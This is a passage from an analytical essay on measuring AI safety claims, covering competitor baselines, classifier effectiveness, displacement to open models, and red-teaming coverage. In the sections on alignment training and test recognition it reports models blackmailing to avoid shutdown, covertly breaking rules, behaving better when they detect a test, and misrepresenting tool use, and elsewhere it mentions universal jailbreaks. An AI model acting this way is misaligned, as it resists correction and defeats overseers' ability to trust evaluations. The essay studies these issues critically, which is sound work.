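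Some promises in the same policy depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that could replace its researchers at competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their precautions before going on. It makes no equivalent promise for when a competitor has an equally capable model with weak protections, although it writes that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances too.

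These promises may soon matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 filing in which Anthropic determined, based on what it expects from future models, that it had met the threshold for accelerating AI research. The day before, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its required safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI's safety advisory group also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments"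 when it decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough. OpenAI attaches none of those conditions to this decision and does not specify whether a high baseline should make the group stricter or more lenient.

Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that a new framework was coming. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the company's April 2025 announcement as the source of the threshold that its model Astra had crossed.

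In September 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that it might lower the security around a model that was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. That month it also removed an earlier line saying that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta's framework of February 2025 has the most demanding test, under which a model reaches the critical level only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two companies release models that could each enable the same attack, neither is critical. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the test.

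Anthropic and OpenAI also use fixed baselines, but to decide whether a model is dangerous. For novel weapons, Anthropic considers whether the model could replace a scarce specialist whom a team would need if the best models available were those of 2023. For novices making known weapons, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements, compares the model with the tools available in 2021. A fixed year prevents a threshold from drifting upwards as models improve. But a company can classify a model as dangerous by comparing it with 2021 or 2023, then decide how much protection the model needs by comparing it with what rivals sell today.

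### Why companies look at the present world

The present world is the correct counterfactual for a company considering a single release. If the fifth developer in the table cancelled its release, the attacker's chance of success would be 13%, not 5%. Blaming that developer for all 10 points would repeat the forest developers' mistake of comparing a project with a world that was never going to exist. Blaming every developer for the difference from the pre-AI world would assign 30 points of blame (2 + 4 + 6 + 8 + 10) for a rise of 10.

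Anthropic also argues that if a careful company paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Safeguards also require money and time. Williams and colleagues, who criticize the practice, accept that it seems reasonable for a company to reduce protections that do not make the world appreciably safer.

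Other industries sometimes reason this way. European transport regulators have a principle that a new system must be no more dangerous than the state of the art. But a new train often replaces an old one, whereas a new AI model usually joins the models already in use, so the risks can accumulate. Williams and colleagues also doubt that any regulator would let an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

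Assessing one company at a time can also hide a large harm. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would cause a fatal cancer. Each owner can correctly say that the worker would have fallen ill without their mine, so each mine's marginal effect is zero. But the five together caused the disease, and courts in some countries would hold every owner liable. Similarly, if five companies release equally capable models, any one of which raises an attacker's chance of success from 5% to 15%, no company can reduce the risk by withdrawing only its own model.

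The right baseline therefore depends on who is making the decision. One company can prevent only the risk that its own release would add. A government that could stop all five releases, or five companies that could agree to hold back together, would be choosing between 15% and 5%, so they need the pre-AI baseline. Critics who call marginal risk an excuse for recklessness have a good point here, because a company that treats its rivals' conduct as fixed ignores the possibility of an agreement with them. Their moral objection also has merit, since we do not usually let people endanger others because somebody else already does.

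Using a rival's model as the baseline is also difficult in practice, because a company has to know how capable that model is and how well the rival protects it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections while still unsure whether the model had crossed the company's own threshold, and it knows far less about other companies' models. Rivals also keep some of their safeguards secret. Williams and colleagues warn that companies may overrate their own protections and underrate their competitors'. A company that wants to spend less on safeguards gains from a pessimistic estimate of its rivals, just as a forest developer gains from a pessimistic baseline.

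Even perfect assessments would not stop standards from slipping. If one careless developer can lower the baseline for everybody, the least responsible company in effect sets the industry's standard. Standards can also erode gradually, as in the table, through small, defensible changes by each company. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival slows the decline caused by a careless developer, but it doesn't set a minimum. If the rival lowers its safeguards again, OpenAI could lower its own again and still be the safer of the two.

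The conference paper on baselines recommends that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Knowing the baseline would let readers add up the risk from each step, but someone would still have to decide how much total risk is acceptable.

### When lowering safeguards adds nothing

Suppose a rival has released a capable model with weak safeguards, and a second company with an equally capable model is thinking of lowering its own to match. Williams and colleagues list three conditions that would have to hold for the risk of misuse to stay the same:

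- Attackers know about the rival's model.
- They can switch to it easily.
- They gain nothing by using both models together.

Williams and colleagues consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely. An attacker may not know which model is most helpful and may use the most famous one. A model whose files anyone can download may need expensive hardware and some skill to run. Two models with different strengths may do more harm together than either could alone.

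The argument for matching a rival also depends on the rival's model staying available. A rival that runs its model on its own servers can repair the safeguards later, and a company that lowered its own safeguards to match would then have the weaker ones. But nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The argument is strongest when the rival's model is free to download, well known and easy to run.

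These conditions concern people who are looking for dangerous help. Accidents are different because their number depends on how many people use a model. Suppose a weakly protected chatbot gives seriously harmful medical advice to one user in 100,000. If a company with 100 million users lowers its safeguards to that level, about 1,000 of its users will receive such advice, in addition to the people a rival's chatbot was already harming.

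The argument is also weak for the risk that a company loses control of its own model. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of escaping control, and note that a second such model could double the risk. If each of *n* developers has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, and the chances are independent, then

total risk = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

and one more developer adds p(1 − p)ⁿ.

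| Chance for each developer | Total with four | Total with five | Added by the fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 4.9% | 0.96 points |
| 10% | 34.4% | 41.0% | 6.6 points |
| 50% | 93.8% | 96.9% | 3.1 points |

If each of five developers has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the fifth adds almost a full percentage point to the total risk, so the others' carelessness is almost no excuse. If each has a 50% chance, the fifth adds only 3 points, because the other four will probably cause a catastrophe anyway. The marginal argument is therefore strongest when a catastrophe is already very likely without the fifth developer.

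The chances may not be independent. Developers use similar methods, so the same hidden flaw could affect all their models. In that case, the fifth model would add less risk than the table shows. It would add more if models that had escaped control could help each other, a possibility Williams and colleagues raise.

### Counting rivals on both sides

A company that counts rivals' models when it judges the harm of a release must also count them when it judges the benefit of its safeguards. Suppose an attacker's chance of success is 5% without AI and 15% with a capable model that has no safeguards. A company builds an equally capable model and adds safeguards that would limit that chance to 6% if no other model existed.

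| Attacker's chance of success | No other AI | An equally capable, unguarded rival |
|---|---|---|
| Company releases nothing | 5% | 15% |
| Company releases the model without safeguards | 15% | 15% |
| Company releases the model with safeguards | 6% | 15% |
| Harm of the unguarded release | 10 points | 0 points |
| Benefit of the safeguards | 9 points | 0 points |

Either column is a coherent account. In the first, the model is dangerous and the safeguards remove most of the danger. In the second, the release does no harm and the safeguards do no good, because a blocked attacker goes to the rival. A company that takes its harm from the second column and its benefit from the first can announce that its model adds nothing to the risk and that its safeguards prevent 9 points of it. Those claims can't both be true in the same world. A simple identity shows why:

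harm of guarded release = harm of unguarded release − benefit of safeguards

With the mixed figures, the right-hand side is 0 − 9, which would mean that releasing the guarded model cuts the attacker's chance from 15% to 6% while the rival's model is still available. Some releases may really have a negative figure, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. The model might help defenders more than attackers, or attackers might try it and get caught when they would otherwise have used an unmonitored tool.

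If the rival's model is less capable and gives the attacker a 12% chance, an unguarded release raises that chance to 15%, so safeguards can prevent an increase of at most 3 percentage points. Anthropic would need to estimate how many blocked users would go to competitors' models before it could combine its 95% figure for blocked jailbreaks with an argument that those models make a release harmless.

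OpenAI's clause about rivals passes this test, because the company acknowledges that a rival's weak safeguards limit how much its own can achieve. But the rule only prevents a company from claiming the same points twice. A company could apply it consistently, conclude that its safeguards are worth very little, and drop them.

The second column also assumes that the company's decision won't change what its rivals do. Anthropic's chief executive rejects that assumption in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that Anthropic can make AI less risky overall than it would be if the company did not exist, partly because competitors copy its responsible practices to attract staff and customers. Competitors that copy its precautions may also follow when it weakens them. A company that takes credit for raising its rivals' standards should therefore count the harm it would do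 by lowering them, and it can't call the risk from their models unavoidable.

Amodei still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but on November 30 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. If competitors hold back models they were ready to release and cite Anthropic's decision as the reason, that would be evidence for Amodei's theory. If they release those models as planned and take Anthropic's customers, the argument that one company's restraint achieves little will look stronger.

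## Measuring what a safeguard prevents

Suppose a tester asks a model how to make a nerve agent, and a filter blocks the request. That block represents a prevented harm only if four other conditions hold. First, the model would have answered without the filter. Second, people who really want nerve agents use a service where the filter is running and ask in ways it catches. Third, the answer would have been useful to them, and they can't get it anywhere else. Fourth, at least some of them would have gone on to make the agent and hurt someone. A developer can check the first condition directly, but the others are harder to check. A figure for blocked attacks covers only the first and perhaps part of the second.

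### Three models to compare with

To find out what would have happened without the filter, the tester has to choose a model without it to compare against. One choice is an unrestricted version of the model, trained to be helpful and never refuse. Another is the current model with its safety training intact and only the new filter removed. The third is the last version the company shipped.

Anthropic's 95% figure came from the second choice. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) introduced the company's filters and tested them on attacks kept out of the training data. The table shows how the same result would look against other comparison models. It assumes that an unrestricted model answers everything, and the previous release in the last row is invented.

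| Comparison model | Attacks that succeed against it | Attacks that succeed with the classifiers | Credit in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted model | 100% | 4.4% | 95.6 |
| Same model without the classifiers | 86% | 4.4% | 81.6 |
| Previous release with an older filter | 6% | 4.4% | 1.6 |

All three subtractions are correct. The first measures the combined effect of all the protections, the second what the classifiers add to safety training, and the third what changes for an attacker on the day of the release.

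A company can overstate the total effect of its safeguards if it adds up credits from different comparisons. Suppose the classifiers would have stopped 95% of attacks even on an unrestricted model. Adding safety training after the classifiers would then cut the attack success rate only from 5% to 4.4%, which makes the training look nearly useless. Adding the training first would cut the rate from 100% to 86%. If the training team claims 14 percentage points and the classifier team claims 95, their claims add up to 109 points, but the rate can fall by at most 100.

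The unrestricted model can also affect which answers count as harmful, because Anthropic's testers set the threshold at half the number of grading criteria that this model's answer meets. Suppose the unrestricted model meets 12 criteria. The threshold is then 6, and a leaked answer that meets 7 counts as harmful. If next year's unrestricted model meets 18, the threshold rises to 9 and the same leaked answer no longer counts, even though it would be just as useful to an attacker.

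The 2025 paper's two main results come from different systems. Sharma and colleagues first invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a method that worked on all ten of their forbidden questions. After more than 3,000 hours, nobody had obtained answers to all ten in even half the detail an unrestricted model would give, though participants did extract some harmful information. But the prototype refused too many ordinary requests to be practical. The 95% figure comes from a later version, which the researchers tested with automated attacks. That version raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed by 23.7%. The paper did not show that a system with so few added refusals could withstand 3,000 hours of human attacks.

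### Averages over a list of attacks

Defences that do well against a fixed set of attacks often do much worse against people who can study the defence and adapt. This is partly because attackers abandon attacks that fail, whereas an average success rate, such as 4.4%, gives every attack on the tester's list equal weight.

Suppose the list has 1,000 attacks, of which 44 always work and the rest never do. Anyone who finds one of the 44 will succeed every time. Or suppose instead that every attack works 4.4% of the time. If an attacker's tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is

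1 − (1 − 0.044)ⁿ

which is 36% for ten tries and 89% for fifty. The tester would report the same 4.4% in both cases. Real attempts are not independent, since a filter that catches one phrasing will probably catch a similar one, and a company can ban an account that keeps trying. But an attacker who learns from each failure may also do better than the formula predicts.

Paying people to attack the system is therefore a more realistic test. Cunningham and colleagues found 13 serious failures in Anthropic's earlier classifiers over 695,000 test queries. Four of the attacks worked on every target question and had taken an average of 27 hours to find. The first version of the replacement had two serious failures in 226,000 queries, less than half the earlier rate.

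That is encouraging, but it rests on only 15 failures. If both systems were equally easy to break and the failures were independent, the new one would have two or fewer of them about a quarter of the time. A cheaper version had five failures in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as the first replacement, although the researchers had changed the questions and the payments. Experts outside the paid programme still found universal attacks on that version, with a lot of effort and some automated tools. Nobody found one on the final system in more than 1,700 hours of testing.

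Hours are a more useful measure than queries because they indicate how much effort an attack takes, but they depend on who is attacking. In 2026 Anthropic built an automated attacker and, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, compared it with participants in its bug bounties between April and September. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* reports that the automated attacker did better in 23 of 24 tests and found weaknesses within 48 hours. So a system that has survived a thousand hours of human effort may fail quickly against a good automated attacker, and even a strong attacker misses some failures.

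Success rates can also overstate the danger, because getting past a filter can make the model less competent. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a difficult science exam while using two of the attacks that had worked. Its score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. A novice who gets a wrong answer this way may not be able to tell that it is wrong. The researchers don't find these drops very reassuring, because the large difference between the two attacks suggests that somebody could find a third that impairs the model less.

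### Eleven months without the filter

A test result applies only where the safeguard is switched on. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in August. From May 2025 to April 2026, its classifiers against biological weapons did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so nobody reviewing the logs would have noticed.

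The classifiers' test results were accurate, but they did not apply to these 50,000 people, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic thinks someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of the outside firms that supplied the contractors.

Anthropic had also accidentally created a large sample of traffic with no filter. It later had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything people had typed during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and deliberate safety testing accounted for another 378. The remaining 62 were unexplained, or roughly one for every two million exchanges.

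This is not a controlled comparison. The contractors had work to do, most of them presumably did not know that the filter was off, and the model that read the transcripts could have missed something. Still, it suggests that dangerous requests were very rare in this group and that the filter would have had little to stop. The filter could still be valuable, because a single successful attack with a biological weapon could kill a great many people. But its value depends on a few cases that would barely change an average over millions of exchanges.

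### Training on something like the test

A company can train a model to behave better instead of filtering its answers. It then has to show that the training also changed how the model behaves outside the test.

Anthropic had found that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this behaviour from Claude Sonnet 4. They trained copies of the model on different material, then tested them in three fictional scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The sizes of the training sets are in tokens, the word fragments that models read.

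| Training material | Size | Misbehaviour in the test dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two rows show equally good results on the test, but the results differed in a broader automated audit for misbehaviour in other situations. The model that had learned to give advice did best in the audit, while training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour there. So a fall from 22% to 1% on the test could reflect a general improvement or almost none.

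Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this problem. It was trained on dilemmas like those in the test and almost never blackmailed anyone when tested. But Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. They warn that such training can make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Similarly, a forest developer could get good inspection records by protecting only the plots that inspectors visit.

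Narrow improvement seems to be common. Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports similarly disappointing results. Researchers gave a model documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs partway through its training. The effects of the documents about badly behaved AIs tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. On more realistic tests, the kind of document made little difference.

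In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, however, documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AIs did improve behaviour, and the gains survived later training. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training against ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in long conversations with an auditor, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Researchers already knew how to measure these faults. The results may not conflict, because reducing deception on a second test of deception is probably easier than improving a model's conduct in situations nobody thought to test.

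### Models that recognize a test

A separate audit does not help if the model recognizes that it is an audit. If *a* is the share of test runs in which the model recognizes a test, then

measured misbehaviour = a × (rate when it recognizes a test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it does not).

Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it recognizes a test and 20% of the time otherwise. Before safety training, it recognizes 30% of tests, so the measured rate is 14.3%. After training, it recognizes 80%, and the measured rate is 4.8%. The company could report that it had cut misbehaviour by two-thirds. In real use, where the model has no test to recognize, it would still misbehave 20% of the time.

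In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, tried to find out how much of an improvement came from a model recognizing that it was being tested. They had trained OpenAI's model o3 to reason about written rules against deception before acting. In tests unlike its training, the rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested. It took fewer covert actions when the researchers edited this reasoning to suggest a test, and more when they edited it to suggest a real situation.

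Changing the model's reasoning is better than comparing runs that mention a test with runs that don't. The scenarios that look most artificial may also tempt a model least, and a simple comparison would not separate the effect of awareness from the effect of weaker temptation. The experiment showed that awareness affects behaviour, but it could not establish how much of the drop from 13% to 0.4% was due to awareness. The researchers said they could not rule out that awareness contributed.

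This method works only if a model writes down the reasoning that matters. If a model recognizes a test but doesn't write that down, there is no passage to alter. Newer models seem to write down such reasoning less reliably. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

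Researchers can instead find the pattern of activity inside the network that goes with recognizing a test, suppress it, and run the test again. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* discusses how Lindsey's team did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often in some of the tests, which suggests that recognizing the tests had been improving its scores. Suppressing a pattern may have side effects, so researchers also need to check that an equally large but random change doesn't make the model behave worse too.

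With this technique, a company could run four tests instead of two: with and without the safety training, each with and without the suppression. The effect of training when the model does not recognize the test matters most for real use, and in the invented example above that effect is zero.

### Where blocked people go

Even a safeguard that works perfectly in real use blocks only what people try to do with one company's model. Suppose people make 1,000 harmful requests and the safeguard blocks 900 of them. If 80% of the people it blocks get what they want somewhere else, 720 of those requests still succeed. The safeguard has then prevented 180 requests from succeeding, or 18% of the original 1,000.

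requests prevented = requests blocked × (1 − share that succeed elsewhere)

The 900 should include only requests that the model would have answered without the safeguard. If the model would have refused 140 of them anyway, the safeguard accounts for 760 blocks and prevents 152 requests.

Carbon market rules generally require project developers to estimate displacement and subtract it from their credits. An AI company that reports only how many attacks it blocked has left this step out. Estimating displacement mostly requires information about other companies' models, and two recent tests provide some of that information for cyberattacks.

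In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that anyone can download. They report that it can build complete attacks on software by itself, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview can. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but none worked on the guarded Claude models they tested. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) gave each of six models 1,849 prompts asking for help with attacks. The most permissive model, which was also free to download, gave a harmful answer to 44% of them. All the closed models from leading companies stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%.

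If everyone whom a safeguard blocks then tried a downloadable model, and these rates applied, the sum would come out as follows.

| Share of blocked requests that succeed elsewhere | Prevented, out of 900 blocked |
|---|---|
| 0% | 900 |
| 44% | 504 |
| 64% | 324 |
| 80% | 180 |
| 100% | 0 |

These are only rough guides. The 44% is for a single message, and a determined person would try again. But some people would never find the other model or would lack the hardware to run it. Both groups of testers also have a commercial interest, because Anthropic competes with Zhipu, and Scale AI, Oathout's company, sells this kind of testing.

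When 80% of blocked requests succeed elsewhere, improving the filter does little good. Blocking 990 requests instead of 900 would stop only 18 more from succeeding anywhere. If the share that succeeds elsewhere fell to 70%, the original filter would stop 90 more. A company in this position might do more good by helping a rival repair its safeguards than by improving its own.

The share of blocked requests that succeed elsewhere also changes over time. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access only to selected defenders, and hardly anyone else had a comparable tool. By September, GLM-5.3 was free to download. If 10% of blocked requests had succeeded elsewhere before that release and 80% did so afterwards, the same filter would have prevented 810 of every 1,000 requests before it and 180 after, with no change in its test scores. The early restriction mostly gave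 defenders time, and its value depends on how much they repaired in those five months.

People who give up after one refusal also differ from people who go elsewhere. Someone with a passing bad idea may drop it, while a professional criminal will switch to another model within the hour. The 180 requests the safeguard prevented probably came disproportionately from people unlikely to do much damage, so it may have prevented well under 18% of the harm. This resembles the adverse selection in the carbon programmes.

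The lack of serious attacks publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 in the month after its release is only weak evidence against the predicted wave of attacks. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the researcher Nathan Lambert observed on October 6, more than a month after the release, that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. In tests, it had built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, so it was capable of them. But people who run a downloaded model on their own computers leave no record with its developer, and investigators often need months to work out who or what was behind an attack.

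If serious attacks using open models remain rare, that would support Lambert's view that the danger of these models has been exaggerated. It would also mean that the safeguards on equally capable closed models had been preventing fewer attacks than their developers supposed, because people could get the same help from open models and few did serious harm with it.

### Blocks, bans and bugs

Companies can easily count how often their safeguards act, and the counts are often large. But it is hard to work out from these counts how much harm the safeguards prevented.

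Anthropic's newer classifiers flag about 0.05% of ordinary traffic. At that rate, they would have flagged about 66,500 of the contractors' 133 million exchanges. The later review found 1,197 high-risk transcripts in the same traffic, including those from Anthropic's own testers. Even if the classifiers had caught every one, about 98% of their flags would have been on something else. The comparison is rough because contractors are not ordinary users and a transcript can contain several exchanges. But when dangerous requests are this rare, even a filter that seldom flags harmless requests will mostly stop harmless ones, so a company that reported all 66,500 flags as blocked threats would greatly overstate the number it had stopped.

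Bans have similar problems. Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts between January and June (Anthropic, 2026). The reasons include breaking the rules on which countries it serves, so many of the account holders may not have intended any harm. About 398,000 people appealed, and the company reversed 42,000 bans, or roughly one appeal in ten. The share of all bans that were mistakes could be lower, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal, or higher, because some people who were banned unfairly may just open another account.

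Bad actors whose accounts are closed can open new ones or use someone else's. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a customer's access key and used it to attack other organizations for about three weeks. Closing an account ends one means of access, so the harm this prevents depends on how quickly the person finds another.

The same document contains Anthropic's most detailed evidence about real misuse, with cases ranging from Russian espionage to fake dating apps. Anthropic looks at the speed, scale and depth of the attackers' operations to try to judge how much more harm they did with AI than they would have done without it. This is the right question, but no one observed the same groups working without AI. Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable, so the cases can't show what a typical ban achieves. The company notes that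 anyone can download software for running such attacks.

Anthropic found no malicious activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of someone copying a model's abilities. Strong safeguards may explain this, or misuse may have been displaced to Anthropic's less capable models. Attackers were already managing well with Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and may have had no reason to try a better-guarded model.

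Counts of blocked requests miss some of a safeguard's benefits. A filter widely known to be good may discourage people from trying, so that the count falls as the protection improves. A block can also alert investigators to a whole operation, and Anthropic says it passes what it learns to the authorities and other companies. A rising count might mean better detection, more abuse or a filter that has become too sensitive.

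Fasano and colleagues credit the defenders who had early access to Mythos Preview with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a repair and users install it. The repair also matters only if an attacker would have exploited the flaw before other defenders found it. Suppose programmers repair 6,000 of the 10,000 flaws, attackers would have used 2% of those, and other defenders would have caught half of that group in time. Early access would then have prevented attacks through 60 flaws. That could be a very good result if one of them was in software that runs hospitals or power stations. But publishing a repair also shows attackers where the flaw was, and some of the criminals Anthropic tracked specialize in breaking into systems that don't yet have the latest fixes. Finding the flaw may have made an attack on those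 systems more likely.

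## What red-teaming leaves unfound

Red-teaming, the deliberate search for a system's failures by people or programs acting as adversaries, gives a developer a list of things to repair. It doesn't show how long the complete list would be. Coverage is the share of a system's real failures that testing has found:

coverage = failures found ÷ failures that exist

Testers can count the failures they find, but nobody knows how many the system has. Ten failures are half the total in a system that has 20 and 1% in a system that has 1,000, but the testers' report would look the same in both cases. Hours spent and prompts tried measure only effort. A thousand hours without a discovery could mean that few failures remain, or that the testers looked in the wrong places.

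Researchers sometimes use "coverage" to mean something easier to measure than the share of failures found. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) calculates a "coverage score" from how many of six threat categories an automated tool has triggered. A tool could score six out of six by finding one failure in each category, however many it missed.

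### What companies and outside testers report

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, a spokesperson said that red-teaming had taken about 5,000 hours. SC World reported that at least three groups of researchers nonetheless claimed to have jailbroken the model. The following year, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the safeguards on GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many forbidden requests. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version.

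OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated July 9, describes a much larger effort, in which the company used over 700,000 hours of computing, equivalent to about 80 years on a single A100 chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. Four private firms also attacked the system for more than a month, and OpenAI says that before launch it dealt with everything they found. Yet AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of its own testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block these too, but AISI expects more testing to find similar ones. A reader who saw only the 700,000-hour figure could easily have concluded that little was left to find.

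Later that month, the research organization FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It had found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, or for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at an estimated cost below $14,000. This doesn't necessarily conflict with AISI's results, because AISI tested before launch and could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and could see immediately how the filters had classified each attempt. Neither result measures coverage. The $14,000 is a price below which one team's attacks failed, and it doesn't show how many other attacks would work at that price or a higher one.

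Some published figures are percentages of a test set, which can be mistaken for coverage of all possible attacks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refuses 91.5% of the requests in the company's set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also reports that its monitoring system caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology examples in a test set and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. These sets contain only examples that OpenAI collected or wrote, so an attack of a kind that nobody thought to include can't lower the score.

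### What a clean test rules out

Even a test that finds nothing can limit how often failures occur. If a system fails with probability *p* on each use, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

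p ≈ 3/n

When red-teamers find no failures in *n* trials, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate at 3/*n*. If the rate were higher than that, *n* trials without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures at that rate in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
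| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could be zero, but it could also be 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a system would fail about 10,000 times in 10 million uses, and popular AI systems handle far more uses than that.

The rule requires independent trials, and 3,000 rewordings of the same ten questions are closer to ten independent trials than to 3,000. It also assumes that the trials come from the same mix of uses the system will meet after release, and adversaries change that mix. A prompt found in one in a billion ordinary conversations will hardly ever appear in a random sample, but once somebody posts it online, everyone who copies it may succeed.

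For ordinary use, a developer can nearly meet the requirement. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last answer and had an unreleased model write a new one. They measured how often the new answers broke OpenAI's rules or misled the user, used these rates as forecasts, and checked them against what happened after release.

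When the rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by at least half between releases, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The worst error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums and behaves as though it had carried out a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real figure was 35.2. The researchers blame this mainly on differences between their simulation and the real service, which better engineering might remove.

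A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not show up in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it even once would be about 10%.

### The chance of meeting something new

Testers usually do find failures, and the pattern of what they find contains information about what they have missed. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply an old statistical result to software. If users send in *n* reports, and *s* faults appear in exactly one report each, then

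chance that the next report names a new fault ≈ s/n

If 30 faults each appear only once in a pile of 2,000 reports, a report drawn at random has a 30 in 2,000 chance, or 1.5%, of describing a fault that no other report mentions. The next report to arrive should have about the same chance of describing a new fault.

This estimate is too high on average, which is why the paper calls it an upper bound, but a single estimate can easily be too low. In one simulation, with 20 equally common faults and 25 reports, it reached or exceeded the true value only 53% of the time. The authors tested it only on invented populations, because public bug records don't show how many users ran into each bug.

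Like the rule of three, the method needs reports from people using the system in the ordinary way. It can then estimate how much faults affect users, which a count of faults can't do, because ten faults in an obscure menu trouble fewer users than one on the sign-in screen. But an attacker will search the obscure menu, so for deliberate misuse, the number of remaining failures and how hard they are to find matter more than how often people meet them by accident.

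### Estimating the total from overlap

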